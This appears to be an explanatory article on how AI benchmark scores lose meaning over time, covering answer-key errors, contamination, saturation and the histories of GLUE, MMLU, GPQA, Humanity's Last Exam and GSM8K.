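# How AI benchmarks change their meaning over a few years

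## What a benchmark score means and how it stops being informative

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that people use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, math problems, bugs to fix in real software, or pieces of paid office work. Every system gets the same tasks and is scored by the same rule, so a difference in score should reflect a difference between the systems.

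Most current AI benchmarks stay useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two, according to the speakers on *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a 2026 podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. By then the best models all score near the top, so their scores no longer show which is better. Although the tasks stay the same, a point gained or lost on them comes to indicate something different.

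### The parts of a benchmark

People build benchmarks to measure abilities they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, calls such an ability the phenomenon and distinguishes it from the task and metric used to measure it. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key exactly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. Mundane details of a test can weaken it. For example, the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose convenient numbers, and a high score is poor evidence that a model can do the same reasoning with awkward ones.

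The grader is whatever turns an attempt into a mark: a comparison with an answer key, a program that runs tests on submitted code, a second AI model acting as judge, or a person. Models answer differently from one run to the next, so evaluators usually run each task several times and then have to decide what to count. Different choices can give the same model very different scores, all of them correct. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of a model that passes a task 75% of the time. That model passes three times in a row only 42% of the time, but passes at least once in three tries about 98% of the time.

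When the tasks need more than a written answer, the model also works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Hardware also affects scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model with the same scaffold gained 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, when the engineers lifted the limits on memory and processing power.

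The summary score comes last and is usually the percentage of tasks passed. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two things that this percentage might estimate: accuracy on these particular questions, and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions from which they came. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population because the result also depends on which questions happened to be chosen. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider population, and most people who quote a score are referring to the wider population.

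### Four uses of a score

People put scores to four main uses, and each needs something different from the test.

Ranking models is the most familiar use of a benchmark score. It requires only that the order be right, so the gaps between neighbouring models must exceed the measurement error. Benchmark builders seldom check this, and Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Because hardware alone can change scores, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points on this kind of coding test unless the setups match.

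The researchers, product teams and policy staff interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) considered benchmarks highly useful for measuring relative improvement. But tracking progress also requires the test to stay the same, and it often changes. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 of the documents that seven laboratories published with their flagship models. Only a third of the results on agent tasks were comparable with those of the same laboratory's previous flagship.

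Extending a trend into a forecast also requires knowing how much ability a point of score represents, and percentages are an awkward scale for that. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in a 2026 comparison of scaffolds, note that a step from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in ability than a step in the middle of the range. They therefore convert each score p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, the step from 94% to 95% is nearly five times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The logit may not be the right correction for a given test, but using raw percentages assumes that every point represents the same gain in ability, which is usually a worse assumption.

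The remaining use of a score is to trigger a decision or rule about buying, releasing or regulating a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) expects sound evaluations to inform procurement. Akhtar and Reuel's conference presentation *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, under which benchmarks can help determine whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Such decisions depend on the absolute score, so a defect that lowers every model's score by 5 points can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold even though the ranking stays the same. The interviewees in *More than Marketing?* seem to have sensed this problem, since they were more willing to reject a model for a poor score than to accept one for a good score.

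### When the best models look alike

Discriminative power is a benchmark's ability to separate models by more than measurement error. It depends heavily on the number of questions. On a 100-question test, two equally good models that score around 80% could plausibly land 11 points apart by chance, if their errors are independent. With 10,000 questions, that gap shrinks to about 1 point.

When a benchmark can no longer separate the leading models, it may be saturated or stagnant. In the full study of sixty benchmarks behind the presentation, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. For example, five models might all score between 93% and 95% on a test where the highest achievable score is 95%. If the same five models all scored around 20%, the benchmark would be stagnant. Stagnation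 can end, as it did in the presentation's example of the first ARC-AGI puzzle test, where models clustered well below the ceiling until a new kind of model scored much higher.

To tell the two apart, you have to know the ceiling, which is rarely 100%. The noise ceiling is the highest score a fully capable system could honestly reach, given the benchmark's wrong or broken tasks. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the answer key is wrong on 5 of them, and a capable model never gives those wrong answers. The noise ceiling is then 95%. The table shows a model improving on the 95 sound questions.

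| True accuracy on sound questions | Score | Failures | Failures due to the key | Share due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57 | 43 | 5 | 12% |
| 90% | 85.5 | 14.5 | 5 | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1 | 6.9 | 5 | 72% |
| 100% | 95 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Suppose about 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong. When a model's true accuracy is 60%, a randomly chosen failure will nearly always be the model's mistake. At 98%, it will usually be a mistake in the answer key, even though the test hasn't changed. In general, with n questions, k wrong keys and true accuracy p on the rest, wrong keys account for k / (k + (n − k)(1 − p)) of the failures. In this example, that share passes one half at a true accuracy of roughly 95%, which is a score of about 90%. At that score, many people would still read the remaining ten points as room for improvement.

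Real tests can be much worse than this. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists, most of them at Yale, re-examined six physics benchmarks. On three whose questions came mainly from public sources, they reviewed 152 of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures under the original grading. They attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader and 4 to the model. On a benchmark called PHYBench, for example, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had (√6/18)P, which is equal to it. Correcting the errors raised the model's PHYBench score from 26.5% to 90.2% and moved the model from last of three to a near tie for first.

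The scores before and after the audit don't cover exactly the same test, because the auditors removed flawed questions. They also audited only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so any flawed question it happened to pass stayed in. Neither point could plausibly account for a rise of more than 60 points. The table also doesn't show that defects can cause most of the failures even when a score is low, as in the PHYBench case. When that happens, a nearly saturated test looks hard.

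Some of the remaining errors are the models' own, so it would also be a mistake to blame them all on the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of fifteen older benchmarks, most of which the field had set aside as solved. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, label errors explained more than half of the failures, and the rest were real model errors. For example, when asked which of two events happened later, several models named the earlier one more than 85% of the time. On most of the cleaned tests, no model of early 2025 scored 100%, so the flawed keys had hidden some real weaknesses as well as strengths.

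### Four causes of lost information

The benign cause of saturation is mastery. If a test is valid and models can now do what it measures, their scores bunch at the ceiling and the test no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues count this kind of saturation as progress. A mastered test can still help catch regressions. Anthropic moves tasks that its agents have mastered into regression suites, which the agents should pass almost every time, so a drop in the score signals that something has broken. Developers will want to claim mastery, but the claim is only as good as the test's construct validity. When an invalid test saturates, people become falsely confident that the question of ability is settled.

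Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, as when a web scrape picks up the answer file. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for it directly by giving four base models (models before any training as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test, word for word and with the official answers. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, it reproduced 85% of the test set. The paper then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first of the four to last, while two of the others lost about 1.5 points or less. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. It may also be incomplete, since a model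 can have memorised items it did not write out.

Developers can optimise for a test even if none of its questions have leaked. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into what is now called Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that an AI benchmark works only while its score correlates with the underlying ability, and that developers weaken this link when they tune a model to the test or report results selectively.

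Selective reporting can raise scores even if nobody improves or tunes a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, had let a few companies test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best. If ten variants are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten will score, on average, about 3 points above its true level.

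The line between contamination and optimisation is blurry. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and items drawn from the same distribution. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* would class the last of these as optimisation, or "benchmaxxing". That seems more useful, because practising on similar problems can teach a real skill, while memorising an answer doesn't help with any other question. Altering the tasks is one way to test how much skill a score reflects. When Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate in a replication fell from 84% to 68%, though some of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

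The last cause is the benchmark itself, which may have defects, like the wrong keys above, or measure too coarsely to register real differences. Defects are easiest to overlook on tasks that every model fails. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) argues that such a failure becomes useful only once somebody knows why it happens. In Anthropic's experience, a pass rate of zero over many attempts most often means the task is broken.

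Benchmark scores are coarse mostly because each task is marked only as passed or failed. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests whose usual scores divide the top ten models into three distinguishable groups. When they re-marked the same runs by whether each had matched the median human contestant, all ten models tied, although nearly half of the runs on the benchmark had beaten that human. They also re-ran some Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded measurements that the tests normally compute and then discard. On one task, three models passed every time, but one had a median speedup of 10.9-fold while the others had only 1.3-fold, about the same as the benchmark's reference solution.

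These causes can occur together, and one can be mistaken for another. A model that had memorised the answer key of the 100-question test would reproduce its five wrong answers along with the right ones. It could score 100, 5 points more than a physicist or mathematician who answered every question correctly, and the result would look like mastery unless somebody had audited the key.

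## Exams with fixed answers: from GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

The most familiar kind of AI benchmark works like a school exam. Each question has one accepted answer, so marking costs almost nothing, which is much of the appeal. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly replaced these exams with harder ones. Each time, they also changed where the questions came from and how they chose which to keep, and those choices strongly influenced what a high score would mean.

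### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018 Wang, Singh and colleagues released *GLUE*, a set of nine tests of English comprehension. In one test, the system must judge whether a film review is positive. In another, it judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in several, whether one sentence follows from another. The overall score averages the nine results, to favour systems that handle many kinds of language task over those that specialise in one.

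The best system at GLUE's launch scored about 70. Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* set the human baseline at 87.1, using the majority vote of five crowdworkers who had been given 20 practice examples per task. Google's BERT model reached 80.5 in October 2018, and another model, XLNet, had 88.4 by July 2019, fifteen months after the launch.

Largely the same team had already published *SuperGLUE* in May 2019. They picked eight tasks on which BERT still trailed people badly, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences or who a pronoun refers to. BERT-based systems scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. Models from Microsoft and Google passed the human score in January 2021.

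Passing the human score on GLUE meant less than it sounds, because the people had seen 20 examples of each task, while the models had trained on up to several hundred thousand. Nangia and Bowman called their figure a conservative estimate of human performance.

Models could also answer correctly without doing the reading a task seemed to require. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on sentence pairs from MultiNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, but hid the first sentence of each pair. Judging whether the second sentence follows from the first should require seeing both, but the classifier chose correctly among three options 53% of the time. Crowdworkers had written the second sentences, and they often used words like "nobody" or "never" when they needed a contradiction. A year later, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*,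 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen took a BERT model that scored 84% on MultiNLI and tested it on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The model usually judged that the second sentence followed from the first, apparently because they share nearly all their words.

In 2021, Bowman and Dahl set out four criteria for benchmarks in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* A good score should imply real skill at the task, the labels should be reliable, the test should be large and hard enough to detect differences between models, and it should expose harmful social biases. They thought most benchmarks of the time failed to meet these criteria. They also argued against building tests from questions that a current model gets wrong, as the Dynabench platform did. Such a test can omit much of what the task requires, because the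 model already handles it, and focus too heavily on that model's particular weaknesses.

Raji, Bender and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, also from 2021. They argued that no finite collection of tasks can represent language understanding in general, and that the tasks in benchmarks like GLUE were chosen largely because they were available. On this view, a harder GLUE would have had the same problem. The objection applies to the label "general" more than to the individual tests, since a pronoun test can still be a good measure of how well a model handles pronouns.

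People also disagree about whether solving such a test matters. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argues that models' success on Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles like those in SuperGLUE, was a meaningful sign. He says a computer that handles language flexibly is useful even if it reasons imprecisely. His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubts that the world would have changed much if progress had stopped there.

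### MMLU and its answer key

MMLU, short for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, tested knowledge, whereas earlier exams had tested reading. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published it in September 2020. Students had gathered nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from high-school maths to professional law, mostly from practice exams and other material that was free online. The best model tested, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Crowdworkers scored 34.5%, and guessing would give 25%.

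The paper also gives an expert score of 89.8%, which people later treated as the threshold for "human expert level". Hendrycks and colleagues estimated this score rather than measuring it. They used the 95th-percentile score for exams with published results and made an educated guess for the rest. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and Google announced 90.0% for Gemini Ultra that December, using 32 samples per question. Scores then barely rose, with OpenAI's o1 reaching about 92% in late 2024.

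Flawed questions explain a good part of why scores stopped rising. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts re-examine 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, because the wording is unclear, no option is right, several are, or the key marks the wrong one. If a fully able model gets all of those questions wrong, the noise ceiling is 93.5%. If it gets a quarter of them right by luck, as it might on a four-option test, the ceiling is about 95%. By late 2024 the best models were within a few points of that ceiling, so a one-point lead could easily come from matching the key's mistakes.

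The errors are also concentrated in certain subjects. Experts found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a model's virology score was a poor measure of its knowledge of the subject.

Wang, Ma and colleagues released *MMLU-Pro* in June 2024 to try to keep MMLU useful for longer. They ran eight small open models on the original questions and removed any that more than four answered correctly. They added harder problems, mainly in science and engineering, and raised the number of options from four to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing most of the new wrong answers. Experts then checked the result, since some of the machine-written "wrong" answers might be right. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, about 16 points below its MMLU score. Working step by step also helped much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, which suggests that the new test depended more on reasoning and less on recall. By the end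 of 2025, roughly eighteen months after its release, the best models had reached about 90%.

### Why GPQA lasted two years

Rein, Hou and colleagues built *GPQA* in 2023 to study how people might supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. They needed questions whose answers a capable outsider could not check.

People who had a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working towards one, were paid to write the multiple-choice questions in GPQA. An expert in the same field answered each question and criticised it, the writer revised it, and another expert answered the revised version. Then three experts from other fields tried it. They could search the web freely but could not ask an AI model, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. Writers earned bonuses when experts in the field got a question right and when those from other fields got it wrong.

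On the 448 questions of the main set, experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised once they saw the answer. The outsiders scored 34% and GPT-4 scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most later reports use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the experts agreed with the answer key and most of the outsiders failed.

In September 2024, o1, the first widely known model to reason at length before answering, scored about 77% on Diamond. Experts recruited by OpenAI scored about 70%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 92%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, dropped the test from its composite index, describing it as exceptional but now saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

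Burnham dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release. Some maths tests that were supposed to be hard were saturated as soon as o1 appeared, while GPQA scores jumped but did not reach saturation. He attributes the difference to the money and effort spent on having several experts try each GPQA question.

That seems right, and the dates suggest why the effort was worthwhile. Models overtook the experts within ten months, but the test still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones for more than a year afterwards. This was possible only because the answer key had few enough errors for the difference between scores of 77% and 92% to be real. MMLU-Pro, which had 12,000 questions and appeared seven months later, stopped distinguishing models at about the same time.

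GPQA Diamond's small size became a problem as scores approached 90%. With only 198 questions, two equally good models could score about 6 points apart by chance at that level, if their errors are independent. By then, all the leading models were within 6 points of each other.

GPQA also disappointed people who had expected its scores to predict broader effects. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer such questions to affect the economy much more than models did when they reached 50%. Burnham replies that the test only ever supported the narrower claim that a model that does well will probably solve other self-contained, graduate-level science problems. GPQA could not measure how much that helps a working scientist.

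### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI, a data company, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, intending it to be the last academic exam of its kind for AI. According to Epoch AI, it has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The questions range from translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions to identifying tiny anatomical structures in birds.

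*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) selected its questions against current models, a practice Bowman and Dahl had warned about. Each question was tested on leading models at submission and rejected if they answered it correctly, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 submission attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

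This filter lets wrong answer keys through. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer attached, and that no model gave that wrong answer. All 3,500 would pass, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed. The real figure would differ, partly because contributors could revise a question and try again, but the share of mistakes rises as models get better at the sound questions. In other exams, wrong keys account for most of the remaining failures only near saturation, but an exam made of questions that models failed can start out that way.

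GPQA's filter had a safeguard against wrong answer keys that the filter for Humanity's Last Exam lacked. Outsiders would also have missed a GPQA question with a wrong key, but the experts would have disagreed with the key and the writer would have lost the bonus. For Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers had to catch such errors, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

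FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used its own agent and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of them, give or take 4 points. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and theory predicts that the element would be a solid.

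The exam's makers then did their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at 18%. Much of the gap between the two figures seems to come from how disputed questions were counted. The makers' figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

Physics questions appear to have errors at least as often as the lower estimate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 multi-step physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue requires a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The official answer uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

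Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% of questions that did not pass overstates the error rate, because the protocol was deliberately cautious and also covered the worked solutions, which do not affect a model's score. The change in scores is a better guide. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the test, which fits the other audits.

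Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair the flawed questions. Human experts made the final decisions, but this may still have biased some answers towards what models tend to say.

### From 8% to 74%

In the first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8% (Texas A&M, 2026). All three had been used to filter the questions, so they had already failed nearly every one once. They could score above zero mainly because a model's answers vary between runs and some guesses are lucky. The 8% was therefore largely a result of the selection rule and a poor measure of how much o1 knew.

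By November 2026 the figure was 74.2%, which Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The scores in between come from several versions of the exam.

| Reported | Model | Score | Questions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8% | Original exam | None |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | Original exam | None |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4% | Original exam | Search and code |
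| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | 2,158 text-only questions | None |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | HLE-Diamond | None |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Original exam | Yes |

Models clearly improved a great deal, since differences between versions of the test could not explain a rise from 8% to 74%. The size of any single improvement is harder to judge when the scores come from different versions. Artificial Analysis, for instance, leaves out the questions with images so that it can compare models that cannot process them.

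Models also probably have less room to improve on the exam than their scores suggest. If 16% of the answers in the key are wrong across the whole exam, as in the physics sample, a model that never gives one of those wrong answers can score at most 84%. A score of 74.2% would then mean that the model gets about 88% of the correctly keyed questions right.

Tools affect scores more than the choice of questions does. In Google's February 2026 comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 44.4% to 40.0% without tools. When both could search the web and run code, Opus led by 53.1% to 51.4%.

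Without tools, a model has to rely on facts about Palmyrene script stored in its parameters and do any calculation without running code. With tools, it has to choose what to search for, judge the sources it finds, and write a program where one would help. That is closer to how a scholar works and arguably the more useful ability, but the score without tools is a better measure of what a model has learned.

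Scale AI describes using search-equipped models from OpenAI and Perplexity to flag questions in Humanity's Last Exam that might be searchable, then removing by hand those whose answers were easy to find. This kept out questions that a quick search could answer, but it offers less protection against an agent that reads and calculates for an hour.

A model with web access may also find the exam's answer key, including its wrong answers, because the questions and answers are public. Google blocked certain sites during its runs with search for this reason. A score with tools therefore depends partly on how thorough the tester's block list is.

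Zoom published its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* in response to this confusion. It criticizes Scale AI's official leaderboard for leaving out tool use and says that chatbots asked for the record all give the wrong one. The confusion is real, though Zoom sells AI products and so has an interest in publishing such a table.

### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Research communities helped revise it. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores on the two exams are not directly comparable, because 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions include images and its earlier runs had no image questions.

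The exam still distinguishes between models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on it without tools in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, the highest among models whose developers publish their weights or plan to.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half of the exam. Opus's whole lead comes from the knowledge half, where it scored 58% and Astra scored 50%. Web search should help most with the knowledge half, where the leading models still do badly. If search closed the gap there, the two models would score about the same overall.

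### What a new exam has to give up

The same cycle appears well beyond this line of exams. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, ieddeveci (2026) describes a study of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. At least one company's models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025, so models had passed 80% on almost all the older benchmarks. This pattern is partly inevitable, since people design new tests to be hard. Passing 80% is also a looser standard than saturation.

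In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* argued that the usual way of building reasoning benchmarks no longer works. A classic reasoning benchmark is text only, takes an expert no more than several hours, is easy to grade, and sets problems that human experts can solve better than AI. GPQA is Epoch AI's main example. The article argues that a new benchmark now has to give up at least one of these four features, and that dropping any one of them still leaves plenty of room for new benchmarks. All four options take more time and money than the classic design.

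Adding images is the easiest way to make these exams harder. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40% on a task that seems to take people well under half an hour. But with images, a model may fail because it misreads them rather than because it reasons poorly.

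Another option is to use longer tasks, such as playing a long series of card games or writing a compiler as efficient as the ones programmers use. Length alone offers limited protection against rapid gains. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a lot of text at once, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had stayed below 40%. Long tasks also cost more to run, so a test usually includes fewer of them, which makes comparisons between models less precise.

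A benchmark can also include questions whose answers are hard to grade. Epoch AI recommends using judges who already evaluate that kind of work. In 2025 the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's main mathematics contest for school students, marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' proofs. Law reviews and short-story prizes could evaluate AI submissions in a similar way. This method requires the human grading that an answer key avoids, and few fields have criteria as settled as the Olympiad's.

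The last option is to set problems that no human can yet solve but whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI has done this in mathematics with the open problems in its FrontierMath project. Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, also work, because a model can keep improving after it beats the best human result. However, nobody knows in advance what score is attainable, so a low score may be due to the difficulty of the problems as much as the limits of the models.

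HLE-Diamond is a partial counterexample, because it keeps the old format for most of its questions and the best model scored only 68% five months after Epoch AI's article. But much of the remaining room for improvement is in recalling obscure facts, while the article was about reasoning.

Another option, which Epoch AI does not list, is to keep the questions easy and change the scoring. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of four. Five leading models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related prompts. Some of that drop is expected, since a model with a 97% success rate would pass four independent attempts in a row only about 89% of the time.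 But the five models' scores also spanned 12 percentage points under the stricter rule, compared with 2 under ordinary scoring.

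## Mathematics: from school problems to unsolved ones

Mathematics suits the exam format better than most subjects because a program can compare a number with an answer key, and mathematicians seldom disagree about which number is right. Since 2021, the tests have moved from primary-school word problems to problems that nobody had solved, and the harder ones needed new ways of checking answers.

### GSM8K and MATH

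OpenAI released GSM8K in October 2021 with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues. The benchmark has about 8,500 word problems, 1,319 of them reserved for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. OpenAI meant it to test whether a language model could complete several easy steps without a mistake. A version of GPT-3 trained on such problems got about a third right, or about 55% when a second model picked the best of many attempts. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96% in June 2024.

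By then, many of the errors models still made on GSM8K came from faulty problems and answers in the benchmark itself. Vendrow's team, whose audit of older benchmarks also covered GSM8K, published a cleaned version in 2025 that dropped 110 of the test problems and corrected 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B had each made 45 errors on the original, but on the cleaned version Claude made 2 and Llama 17, so the flawed problems had hidden an eightfold difference in errors.

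Even very strong models make a few real errors. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one GSM8K question, though it is something of a trick question that people also miss.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, introduced a test that was meant to be much harder. MATH has 12,500 problems from American school competitions, which usually need an idea as well as arithmetic. The best model scored 6.9%. A doctoral student in computer science who did not much like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. The paper argued that making models bigger would be an impractical way to reach strong results. Forecasters hired by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022. Google's Minerva reached 50% that month. In September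 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a 500-problem sample, which left almost no room to tell newer models apart.

### GSM1k: the same test with new questions

The GSM8K problems had been public for years by 2024, so a high score might have reflected memorization. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from people working without language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and wrote others of similar difficulty.

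The comparison depends on how well the two sets match. The team compared the number of steps, the size of the answers and how quickly people solved the problems. They also showed annotators four old problems and one new one, and asked them to pick the new one. The annotators were right about 22% of the time, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The team kept the new problems private, so that no model could have trained on them.

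A model that had learned to solve such problems should score about the same on both sets, while one that had partly memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new one. The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 percentage points, and a revision reduced the largest drop to 8. For a model that scores around 70%, chance could easily produce a gap of 3 or 4 points between sets of this size, so the largest drops were real. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower on the new set at nearly every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly.

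The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K problems, which should be high if the model had trained on them. Scores tended to drop further for models that assigned higher probabilities, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation between models (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Training on close imitations of GSM8K could explain some of the rest.

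The frontier GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers might have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models might have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

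In 2024, GSM8K scores were a fair measure of frontier models' skill at grade-school math, but they were so close to the maximum that the test could barely show further improvement. Many smaller models' scores were several points too high. Even these models had learned some of the skill. In the paper's first version, for example, Phi-3 scored almost 10 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than 68% of them.

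### AIME and the Olympiad

The AIME provides new questions every year that nobody has to commission. Each exam has 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so they are easy to mark and guessing is nearly useless. OpenAI featured the test prominently in September 2024, when GPT-4o scored 12% on that year's problems and o1 scored 74%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 problems.

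Even a yearly exam quickly becomes less reliable as a benchmark. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that runs models on competitions as soon as the problems come out, found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME. The AIME also has only 30 problems a year, split across two papers. Each problem is therefore worth more than 3 percentage points, and a model whose true accuracy is 90% could score 80% or 100% on a single run.

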